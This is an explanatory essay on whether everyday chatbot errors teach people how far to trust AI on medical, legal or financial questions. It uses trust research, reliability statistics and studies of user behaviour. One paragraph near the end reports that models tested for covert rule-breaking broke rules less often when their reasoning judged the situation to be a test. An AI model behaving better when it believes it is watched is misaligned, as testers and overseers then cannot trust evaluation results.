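# Do everyday AI failures teach people how far to trust AI when it matters?

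## What is appropriate trust, and what would everyday errors have to teach?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot answer questions on almost any subject in ordinary language, and some of their answers are wrong. A person who uses one every day will eventually catch a wrong date, a reference to a book that does not exist or a miscounted list. Such errors usually do little harm, but people also ask chatbots about medicines, contracts and pensions, where an error can do a great deal. In June 2026, 51% of US adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they use chatbots, and 34% of adults use them for at least one of eight health purposes, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026). Researchers who study how people work with machines use the term "appropriate trust" for trust that matches what a system can do in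 the task at hand, so that people rely on it when they have good reason to and check it when they do not. It is an open question whether small errors move people towards appropriate trust in serious matters.

Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot when a film opens, then sees a different date on the cinema's website. The mistake wastes a minute of her time. A month later, she asks the same chatbot whether a new painkiller is safe with the blood-pressure tablets she takes. How should the earlier mistake affect how she treats this answer?

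Whether a wrong date should affect someone's trust in a chatbot's advice about painkillers depends on why the date was wrong. Fortune (2023) described a screenshot from the early days of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, in which a user asked about showings of *Avatar: The Way of Water* in Blackpool. Bing answered that the film had not come out yet, even though it gave the current date as 12 February 2023 and the release date as 16 December 2022. A person who saw this answer could conclude that the chatbot is bad at cinema listings, or that it states nonsense in the same assured tone as fact. Only the second lesson helps them decide how far to trust it about painkillers.

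### Trust and reliance

Much of the research takes its vocabulary from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance means accepting the machine's output or letting it act. Lee and See connected the two using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances permit. Reliance therefore doesn't always match trust. Ruth can distrust the painkiller answer and still follow it because the pharmacy is shut and her back hurts, or trust it and still ring the pharmacist because her daughter insists.

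Overreliance means accepting wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting correct output. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the automated navigation failed. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, expresses reliance as two rates for a given tool and task: how often people accept correct output, and how often they catch incorrect output. Neither rate means much alone, because a lawyer who accepts everything has a perfect acceptance rate but catches no errors.

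Experiments often don't separate people's attitudes from their actions. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers have used the number of times people follow an AI's predictions to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. If that number drops, it can therefore be unclear whether people trust the AI less or only follow it less. The experiments also rarely resemble Ruth's situation. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) surveyed 96 publications on attempts to match people's trust to a system's abilities. They found laboratory and online studies but no field studies. Their search ended in November 2022, days before the release of ChatGPT.

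### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See judged trust by three properties. *Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. *Resolution* is how finely trust changes as capability changes; it is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. *Specificity* is how far trust attaches to a particular function or occasion rather than to the whole system.

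A person can be well calibrated on average and still be wrong about every task. Suppose Ruth and another user, Omar, each ask a chatbot four kinds of question equally often. The figures below are invented.

| Task | Chatbot's real accuracy | Ruth's estimate | Omar's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film release dates | 98% | 80% | 82% |
| Summaries of news articles | 90% | 80% | 81% |
| Clauses in a tenancy contract | 70% | 80% | 79% |
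| Drug interactions | 62% | 80% | 78% |

Over the four tasks, the chatbot is right 80% of the time, and both users estimate exactly 80%. But Ruth is wrong in every row, by 10 to 18 points. She double-checks film dates unnecessarily and trusts drug answers too much. Her trust lacks *functional specificity*, Lee and See's term for telling a system's functions apart. Omar does tell them apart and ranks them correctly, but his trust has poor resolution because it varies by only 4 points while accuracy varies by 36. In practice, he would behave much as Ruth does.

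AI's capabilities also change over time, and trust with high *temporal specificity* changes with them. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, recalled in an interview with Sana Labs that AI had trouble counting the letters in "strawberry" until the newer "reasoning" models came out. A user who still refuses to let a chatbot count anything because of an old failure is relying on outdated information.

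An average is of little use to Ruth because she cannot tell from it which answers to check. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a model that is right only half the time. If its errors follow a pattern that the user knows, the user can still trust it on the cases where it does well. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) draws the same distinction for the confidence scores of language models, the systems behind chatbots. In one of its scenarios, the scores are well calibrated, but cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the correct answers because the scores do not separate right answers from wrong ones sharply enough.

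Many people may also be wrong about a model's average accuracy. In the experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants judging answers to multiple-choice questions generally overestimated the accuracy of the models of the time.

### Trusting AI to do what?

Philosophers similarly distinguish between trusting a person and trusting that person to do a particular thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a neighbour whom you trust to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. The second kind of trust has the three-part form "A trusts B to do X". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* quotes the political theorist Russell Hardin as saying that trust generally takes this form, and adds that people rarely if ever trust anyone completely.

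The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) gave an example close to Ruth's case in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, where she said that one might trust a family doctor to treat a sore throat but not a heart attack. When pollsters ask whether people trust doctors, respondents have to average such judgements, and the distinctions are lost. A survey question about whether people "trust AI" has the same defect, because it has no definite answer until somebody names the task. Jacovi and colleagues built this into their definition of trust in AI, in which a person trusts a model to keep to some "contract", such as giving correct answers to a stated kind of question. They insisted that any discussion of trust make the contract explicit.

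Some philosophers dispute that the three-place form is the basic one. Paul Faulkner points to infants, who trust their mothers with no task in mind. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton compare trust with love, which hardly anyone would analyse as loving a person *for* something. An older doubt is whether "trust" is the right word for machines at all. Katherine Hawley observed that a shelf that gives way can disappoint its owner but cannot betray anyone. A thinner notion is enough for chatbots. Faulkner calls it predictive trust, which means relying on something in the belief that it will deliver. That belief is close to what automation researchers mean by trust.

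The dispute over the basic form of trust does matter in practice, though. If Ruth only ever trusted the chatbot for particular tasks, her trust in its film dates and her trust in its drug answers would be separate attitudes, and an error in one need not affect the other. If she simply trusted "AI", a wrong film date would lower her trust everywhere, including on tasks where the chatbot is excellent. To benefit from the error, she has to lower her trust only on tasks that share its cause.

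### The optimistic view and its rivals

On the optimistic view, people can learn safely from low-stakes errors, because these errors do no harm and come from the same system they will later consult on serious matters. Sitkin's *Learning Through Failure: The Strategy of Small Losses* (1992) is a precedent in management research. As Psych Safety lists them, Sitkin's conditions for a useful failure include a modest scale and a domain familiar enough for people to learn from it, and a wrong film date meets both.

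Mollick told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2024) that nobody knows in advance what AI is good or bad at in a given job, and that the only way to find out is disciplined experimentation, with ten hours of use as a rough minimum. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has made a similar case for whole societies. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* defended gradual release on the grounds that people could experience the benefits and downsides for themselves and work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". Altman, the company's chief executive, still holds to this strategy, and wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability and understand it.

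Users describe learning something like this from experience. Participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reported that hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, had not destroyed their trust. They had adjusted it according to experience and how much the task mattered, and they checked answers more strictly at work than in everyday use. This is the best direct support for the optimistic view, but it relies on self-reports, and O'Neill's complaint about polls applies because people can easily express mistrust without acting on it. The low stakes of everyday errors raise another doubt. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust exists only where the user perceives a risk, and a film date carries almost none. Ruth may be learning how accurate the chatbot is without practising the kind of trust that the painkiller question calls for.

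A rival view is that users apply the lesson only in the domain where they learned it. The novelist Michael Crichton described a newspaper reader who finds a story full of errors, then turns the page and reads the international news with fresh interest. He called this Gell-Mann amnesia, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, and Nielsen's *The "A" in "AI" Stands For Amnesia* applies the idea to AI. The view is hard to dismiss because it doesn't assume that people are foolish. Lee and See count specificity as a virtue, and a person who judges an AI's answers about film dates separately from its answers about drugs is being specific. People also catch errors mostly in subjects they know. In an unfamiliar field, a false answer looks like a true one, so nothing reminds them of the earlier mistake.

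Others accept that trust spreads but think it spreads in the wrong direction. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) collected data on how people infer from one answer what else a model can do. The inferences were predictable, but they matched the models' abilities so poorly that, when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them. Long experience with one kind of question can also mislead. Suppose Ruth looks up fifty film dates, catches one error, and concludes that the chatbot is right 98% of the time. If she applies that figure to drug interactions, where in the invented example it is right 62% of the time, she is 36 points out, twice as far as when she guessed 80%. Her conclusion was correct for film dates, but it made her trust less accurate where it mattered. Axios' *AI is still getting things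 wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raised a related worry, that people may stop checking facts once AI is accurate often enough.

### Four steps from the film date to the painkiller

For the optimistic view to hold in Ruth's case, four things have to happen:

1. She notices that the film date is wrong.
2. She adjusts her trust in the chatbot because of it.
3. The adjustment reaches the question about the painkiller.
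4. She behaves differently there, for instance by asking a pharmacist before she takes the tablets.

Each step can fail even when the others succeed. People easily catch obvious errors, as Axios noted, but miss convincing ones. For example, a date that is a week off looks right to anyone who does not go to the cinema. People can also notice an error without drawing any conclusion about the system. Blind and low-vision participants in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) often blamed low-stakes errors on their own camera alignment or the lighting, and did not change their opinion of the model.

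The third step fails if Gell-Mann amnesia sets in, and experiments on carry-over between tasks test how often errors in one task leave trust in another unchanged. At the fourth step, Ruth may have doubts but no way to act on them. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) uses the term epistemic dependence for situations in which users cannot verify an answer and must rely on cues such as a system's past performance and how it communicates. If Ruth can only accept or reject the answer, doubt may lead her to reject a correct one, which is underreliance. How sure she should be before she skips a check also depends on how serious a mistake would be for her.

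Moderate losses at each step add up. If each of the four steps succeeded 70% of the time, given that the earlier ones had, the lesson would get through about 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

Being careful when the stakes are high does not prove that a person learned it from everyday errors. One of the blind and low-vision participants said, "If it's medicine, I am not going to trust the AI 100%." A person with that rule would check the painkiller answer without ever having seen a wrong film date. To show that seeing the wrong date taught people something, a researcher would have to compare people who saw it with people who did not, and test whether those who saw it catch more of the wrong drug answers without rejecting more of the right ones.

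## How much can everyday errors reveal about reliability in a serious case?

Suppose Ruth is an ideal learner who notices every error the chatbot makes, forgets none of them, and concludes exactly as much as her evidence supports. She asks it a few hundred everyday questions, such as when films came out. Its errors can quickly show her that she should check a serious answer. But even if it makes none, she can hardly ever conclude that a serious answer doesn't need checking.

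### When a check is worth its cost

Whether Ruth should check an answer depends on the probability *p* that it is wrong, the cost *c* of checking it, and the loss *L* if she acts on a wrong answer. Assume for now that a check catches any error. Checking then costs her *c* every time. Relying on the answer unchecked costs her nothing when it is right and *L* when it is wrong, which comes to *pL* on average. She does better without the check when *pL* < *c*, or in other words when

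*p* < *c*/*L*.

Checking a film date on the cinema's website might take Ruth £1 worth of effort, and a wasted trip might cost her £10. Her threshold is 1/10, so she can skip the check if the chatbot gets fewer than 10% of film dates wrong. Suppose she also asks whether to move her pension to another provider. An adviser would charge £100 to check the answer, and a mistake would lose her £50,000, so the threshold drops to 100/50,000, or 0.2%. A chatbot that gets 5% of answers wrong is reliable enough for the film, but its error rate is 25 times too high for the pension. The threshold for the painkiller question is probably lower still, because calling the pharmacist takes a few minutes and a bad drug interaction could put her in hospital.

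Manufacturers have long used a similar rule. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* describes the statistician W. Edwards Deming's version, in which, under certain conditions, a factory minimises its costs by inspecting either every incoming part or none. The choice depends on the share of defective parts, the cost of an inspection and the cost of a missed defect.

Ruth can treat answers differently, though, if something about each one indicates how likely it is to be right. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that gives each AI answer a quick automatic confidence score and can also request a more demanding check, such as inspection by a person. If the scores are well calibrated, the best policy has two cut-offs. The system accepts answers that score above the upper cut-off, rejects those below the lower one, and requests the check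 for those in between. The more harmful it is to accept a wrong answer, the higher the upper cut-off. The scores also have to separate good answers from bad, because calibration alone is not enough to decide which ones to check.

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much checking such scores save on six kinds of financial paperwork. When the AI tools gave no confidence scores, a reviewer had to check everything. When the tools had to cite their sources and state their confidence, the reviewer could skip about half of the output, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. But Ruth's limit for the pension is five times stricter.

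Real checks also miss some errors. If a check catches only a share *k* of them, it saves *kpL* on average, so the threshold rises to *c*/(*kL*). An adviser who spots half of all mistakes is worth paying only when the error rate is above 0.4%. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search, in which a worker who looks for longer is more likely to find the mistake. In one example, a mistake takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, and causes a loss of 600 minutes if it gets through. Checking is then worthwhile only above an error rate of 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that rate, the best plan is to keep looking until the chance that a mistake remains has fallen to 0.85%. Until an AI is accurate enough to use unchecked, therefore, greater accuracy saves the worker time but doesn't reduce the number of mistakes that get through.

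Underestimating the error rate can also do more harm than overestimating it. In the same example, a worker who thinks the AI is ten times more accurate than it is can lose about 33 minutes per task, including the time lost to missed mistakes, compared with about 7 minutes for one who thinks it ten times less accurate. Lijo also ran an experiment in which one AI model reviewed financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted wrong figure. Under the trade-off set in its instructions, checking was worthwhile above an error rate of 4.5%. When Lijo told it the true rate, it missed no wrong figures. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it did no checking on 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. An AI following a trade-off written into its instructions doesn't show how people would behave, but the result illustrates how much can depend on which side of the threshold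 an estimate falls.

### Ten errors, or none

Ruth can estimate *p* by counting errors. Suppose that before her first question she considers every error rate from 0% to 100% equally likely (a uniform prior). After *e* errors in *n* answers, her beliefs about the error rate follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *e* and 1 + *n* − *e*, and her best estimate is (1 + *e*)/(*n* + 2). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this calculation for testing language models on small sets of questions.

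If Ruth catches 10 errors in 200 everyday answers, her estimate of the error rate is 11/202, or about 5.4%. She can be 95% sure that the true rate is above 3.1%, and equally sure that it is below 8.3%. That is low enough for film dates, where her threshold is 10%. It is too high for the pension, where her threshold is 0.2%, provided that the chatbot is no better at pensions than at everyday questions, because even 3.1% is about 15 times that threshold. A single error in the first 20 answers would have let her reach the conclusion about the pension much earlier, because with a true error rate of 0.2%, the chance of seeing any errors in 20 answers is only about 4%.

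Now suppose Ruth finds no errors in 200 answers. The chatbot may still make errors, and the "rule of three" gives an upper bound on how often. If the error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* error-free answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* error-free answers, she can be 95% sure only that the error rate is below 3/*n*. For 200 answers that is 1.5%, more than seven times her threshold for the pension. To get the bound down to 0.2%, she needs about 1,500 error-free answers, which would take ten months at five a day. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the usual textbook formula for a margin of error would wrongly suggest that the chatbot makes no errors, because the margin shrinks to zero when a model gets every question right.

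| Ruth's record | Best estimate of error rate | 95% upper bound | Film date (threshold 10%) | Pension (threshold 0.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 errors in 200 | 5.4% | 8.3% | Rely | Check |
| No errors in 30 | 3.1% | 10% | Rely | Check |
| No errors in 200 | 0.5% | 1.5% | Rely | Check |
| No errors in 1,500 | 0.07% | 0.2% | Rely | Rely |

More generally, she needs about 3*L*/*c* clean answers, so the number grows in proportion to the loss. If the pension were worth a hundred times as much and the adviser's fee stayed the same, she would need 150,000.

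Medical researchers use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and regulators require it, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that anyone who reads that a trial found no harm should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. The same warning applies to Ruth, who can count her 1,500 answers as free of errors only if she has confirmed that each one is correct. An ideal learner is assumed to do this, but a real user may check far fewer.

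Requiring 95% confidence may be too strict. The threshold *c*/*L* compares average costs, so Ruth could use her best estimate instead of an upper bound. She would then need about 500 clean answers, since 1/(*n* + 2) has to fall below 0.2%. The uniform prior is also very pessimistic, because under it she expects half of all answers to be wrong before she asks anything. With a more favourable prior she would need fewer clean answers, perhaps none, but her confidence would then come mostly from whatever justified that prior, such as published tests, rather than from the film dates.

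A clean record can be enough when the stakes are moderate. Thirty answers without an error justify relying on an AI for film dates. In Lijo's study, the AI that drafted the briefs made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, and about 67 clean ones would have justified skipping the review at a threshold of 4.5%. A single good result is much weaker evidence. Ahuja tested 72 combinations of AI model, task and set-up, and 57 produced at least one fully correct run, the kind a company might see in a demonstration. Only 32 met a stricter standard that included 99% accuracy over all runs.

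### What engineers found about proving reliability

Engineers faced the same problem long before chatbots. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), from NASA's Langley Research Center, considered software required to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that failure rate, testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

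Butler and Finelli also asked whether repairing faults as they turn up would help. In an earlier experiment that they reanalysed, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. Extending this trend, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target reliability, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Programmers find and remove the frequent faults early, which leaves the rare ones. Similarly, as AI developers correct the mistakes that users commonly report, everyday errors may become less common but also a poorer guide to how many rare errors are left.

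Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how much test-driving it would take to show that driverless cars are safe. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. If some deaths did occur, estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish how safe the cars were by test-driving alone before putting them on sale.

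*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that this reasoning treats a car's mileage as the only thing known about it. Nobody would build a car without extensive precautions, so the post argues that the better question is how much safe miles add to the confidence people already had. It grants that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise found that the levels of reliability one can scientifically justify are "relatively modest".

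Ruth's threshold of one error in 500 is very lenient by these standards. A hospital or a pension firm could learn something useful by checking 1,500 answers of the relevant kind against a reliable reference. Ruth cannot realistically check that many alone, and her film dates are a different kind of answer.

### How much should carry over to another subject?

The calculation so far assumes that the chatbot is about as accurate on pensions as on films. If its accuracy can differ between the two, Ruth should still use her experience with films to forecast its accuracy on pensions, but give that experience less weight. How much weight depends on how much AI systems differ from one another in overall accuracy and how much a single system's accuracy varies by subject.

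The calculation is easiest with the logarithm of the odds of an error, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), instead of the error rate itself. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 18%, because both roughly double the odds. Suppose that each chatbot has a system-wide mean on this scale, and that its log-odds of error in each domain vary around that mean. Ruth's uncertainty about the system-wide mean has variance *s*². The differences between domains have variance *t*². If both follow a normal distribution and the domains vary independently, the log-odds of error for films have a total variance of *s*² + *t*², and films share only the *s*² part with pensions. When experience moves her estimate for films by one unit, she should therefore move her forecast for pensions by

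*s*²/(*s*² + *t*²).

Bowyer and colleagues use a closely related model, in which a language model has one overall level of performance and its accuracy on each task varies around that level.

Suppose Ruth expected an error rate of 2% for films and for pensions, then found after long experience that the rate for films is 5.4%. Her new central forecast for pensions depends on the share that she carries over:

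| Share carried over | When it is the right share | New forecast for pensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Systems don't differ overall (*s*² = 0) | 2.0% |
| 0.25 | Domains vary three times as much as systems (*t*² = 3*s*²) | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | Both vary equally (*s*² = *t*²) | 3.3% |
| 0.75 | Systems vary three times as much as domains (*s*² = 3*t*²) | 4.2% |
| 1 | A system is equally good at everything (*t*² = 0) | 5.4% |

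The top row is full resetting, which is what Crichton's newspaper reader does on turning the page. The bottom row is full carry-over, in which a person trusts or distrusts "AI" as a whole. Each is rational only under an extreme assumption. Experiments can test whether people carry over about the right share.

In this example, the film errors don't change what Ruth should do. Her forecast of 2% was already ten times the threshold for the pension, so even before asking about any films, she should have planned to see the adviser. For an ideal user, everyday errors change a serious decision only if she was already confident enough to skip the check. If Ruth had expected an error rate of 0.1% for both subjects and then found 5.4% for films, carrying over half of the change would raise her forecast for pensions to about 0.75%. That is above the threshold, so she should then start checking.

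Partial carry-over makes a clean record even less useful. In the case where Ruth expected 2%, suppose she knew that the chatbot's error rate for films was only 0.2%. Carrying over half of the improvement would lower her forecast for pensions to about 0.6%, still three times too high. To lower it to 0.2%, the rate for films would have to be about 0.02%, and by the rule of three she would need about 15,000 correct answers in a row to establish that.

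Nobody has measured *s*² and *t*² for the mix of questions that ordinary users ask, but benchmark scores give a rough idea. In this model, the share to carry over equals the correlation, across AI systems, between performance in one domain and in another. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between those from the same category. Taken at face value, the cross-category figure would justify carrying over about two thirds. That is probably too high for Ruth, because some of the benchmarks cover models released years apart. Old models do worse than new ones at almost everything, which raises the correlations, but Ruth already knows that she is using a recent model. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single general factor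 accounted for about half of the variance in scores, which also points to a share between the extremes.

Factual reliability seems to vary more between subjects than general ability does. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 6,000 difficult questions without letting them search for the answers, and penalised wrong answers but not admissions of ignorance. Claude 4.1 Opus scored best in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health, though newer models have since replaced them. A model's overall intelligence was a poor guide to its factual reliability.

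Ahuja found a more extreme case. One of the four models tested got 92.7% of items right across all six kinds of paperwork, but only 31.9% when it had to reconcile a closing balance with a list of transactions. The other three models got more than 90% right on that task. A firm that judged the weak model by its overall record would have expected an error rate of about 7% in reconciliation, but the actual rate was 68%. The formula for carry-over assumes a normal distribution, which makes so large a drop very unlikely, so the formula works worst for the failures that would do the most damage.

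### What breaks the inference

Even an ideal learner with the right values for *s*² and *t*² can go wrong if the two situations differ in ways that the formula leaves out. Everyday and serious questions often differ in what a correct answer requires. A film has one release date, and the cinema publishes it. Whether a painkiller is safe for Ruth depends on the dose, her kidneys and the other tablets she takes, some of which she may forget to mention. A chatbot could be right about every drug interaction in the textbooks and still give her a harmful answer. Lijo therefore counts clean results only if they come from the same kind of task.

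Companies also replace their models. Butler and Finelli assumed a constant probability of failure, and noted that a changing one makes the problem even harder because testers then have to estimate it separately for each point in time. Over the ten months that Ruth needs for 1,500 answers, the company may well replace the model without changing its name. Her old record then comes from a related but different model, so she should carry over only part of it. That includes the errors, which the new model may no longer make.

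Errors also differ in severity, but the threshold *c*/*L* treats them all as equally serious. If Ruth counts a misspelt drug name and a missed interaction as one error each, her error rate will mostly reflect harmless errors. She needs the rate of harmful errors, which is harder to estimate because they are rarer. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, a few million miles would be enough to compare driverless cars with human drivers on crashes or injuries, but comparing them on deaths takes 275 million. People who learn from experience also tend to neglect rare events.

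Finally, an AI system may act differently when it identifies a situation as a test. In 2025, researchers testing language models for covert rule-breaking found that the models broke the rules less often when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test. This hardly matters for Ruth's film dates, which don't look like a test and which a chatbot gets wrong for more ordinary reasons. It matters more to a company that tests an AI system on staged cases before letting it move money, because good results in those trials may not carry over to real transactions.

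## Do users notice the everyday errors they meet?

Ruth can learn only from the mistakes she notices. If the chatbot gives her the wrong date for a film and she then decides not to see it, she never finds out about the error, and her trust doesn't change. How much she can learn from everyday use depends on how often the chatbot is wrong and how many of its errors she notices.

### How many errors there are to notice

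*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest studies of AI answers about the news. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs, and 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, and included answers that credited a false claim to a news outlet. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with between 30% and 37% for the other three assistants, according to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025).

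The EBU seems not to have repeated its test, and it was still quoting the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Two narrower comparisons suggest that AI answers are getting better. On questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in a BBC study of February 2025 to 37% in the EBU study, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. The start-up Oumi tested AI Overviews, the summaries high up on Google's search pages, on 4,326 searches for the *New York Times*. They were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

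Google told The Deep View that the test had "serious holes" (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026). Oumi had used one AI to grade another, on an old set of questions known to contain errors. The questions also did not resemble what people search for. These objections apply more to the 91% figure than to the improvement, since Oumi used the same questions in both rounds.

Other recent tests are one-off measurements, and their results depend heavily on the subject. In October 2026, researchers put real voters' questions to seven AI tools. On the practicalities of voting, 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, such as by causing them to miss a deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises a report by the US broadcaster NPR. ChatGPT gave wrong or outdated information one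 time in ten and Claude one time in three, though their developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, disputed parts of the findings. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports a 57% failure rate among major models on financial questions. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. It found reliable answers to many of them, but also outdated figures that chatbots presented as current (*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*).

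No single number describes everyday accuracy, but users have plenty of errors to notice. If a user asks five questions a day and 9% of the answers are wrong, they get about three wrong answers a week.

### Can people tell good advice from bad?

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people adjust to how accurate an AI adviser is. Participants first answered 30 hard questions, each with two possible answers, mostly about physics and probability. For example, if a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, on what day is it half the size it will be on day 10? The answer is day 9, though day 5 is tempting. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

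In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned. It argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how many participants switched to its answer. The researchers told some participants the correct answer after every conversation, which is called ground-truth feedback, and never told the others.

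| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 people) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (420 people) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

*Share of participants who adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question. The rows for experiment 3 cover the participants who had conversations; about half of the 420 saw only a one-line hint.*

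Experiment 3 is the strongest test of feedback, because the researchers decided at random who received it. With feedback, 67% of participants followed a model that had been right four times in a row, and 21% followed one that had been wrong four times in a row. Without feedback, 48% followed the consistently wrong model and 38% the consistently right one. That difference could easily be chance, so without feedback, four wrong answers in a row had no detectable effect on whether people followed the next one.

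Participants who received feedback adjusted their reliance to the adviser's record, but a good record could then mislead them. In experiment 3, the adviser argued for the wrong answer to the fifth question, which participants had already answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%. Among those who received feedback, a good record led two thirds to give up their correct answer.

Participants without feedback did notice some of the errors. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations of experiment 2, it persuaded them 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. So they rejected many false answers, yet on the fifth question they trusted the adviser as if it had made no errors. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.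 Ruth might do the same if she half-remembers a different release date from the one the chatbot gives. She would go with her memory and never find out which was right, so she would have no clear reason to trust the chatbot less.

People changed their opinions of the adviser more than they changed their behaviour. In experiment 2, participants rated the adviser that had always been right as making fewer errors, but were no more likely to follow it. In experiment 1, participants who had seen four of the adviser's answers exposed as wrong rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them still adopted its fifth answer. On a question with only two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can pick the opposite answer, but most participants did not. They were very unsure of their own answers to the fifth question, so they had little else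 to go on.

Experiment 4 compared human advisers with AI advisers that used the newer GPT-5. Some of the 386 participants played the human advisers, and everyone who received advice also received feedback. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. They agreed more with the AI from the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a record. A good record helped only the AI. On the fifth question, 90% of participants adopted the answer of an AI that had always been right, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, which is not a significant difference.

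This doesn't show that people would trust a chatbot over a pharmacist. The human advisers were other members of the public, who had to defend an assigned answer and had chosen the opposite one themselves about half the time. Some supported true answers with invented facts, such as Mount Everest being less than a mile tall. The AI's messages were also about four times as long. But the high initial trust matters for Ruth, because if people start out trusting AI and lower their trust only when somebody shows them its mistakes, the mistakes they miss won't lower it.

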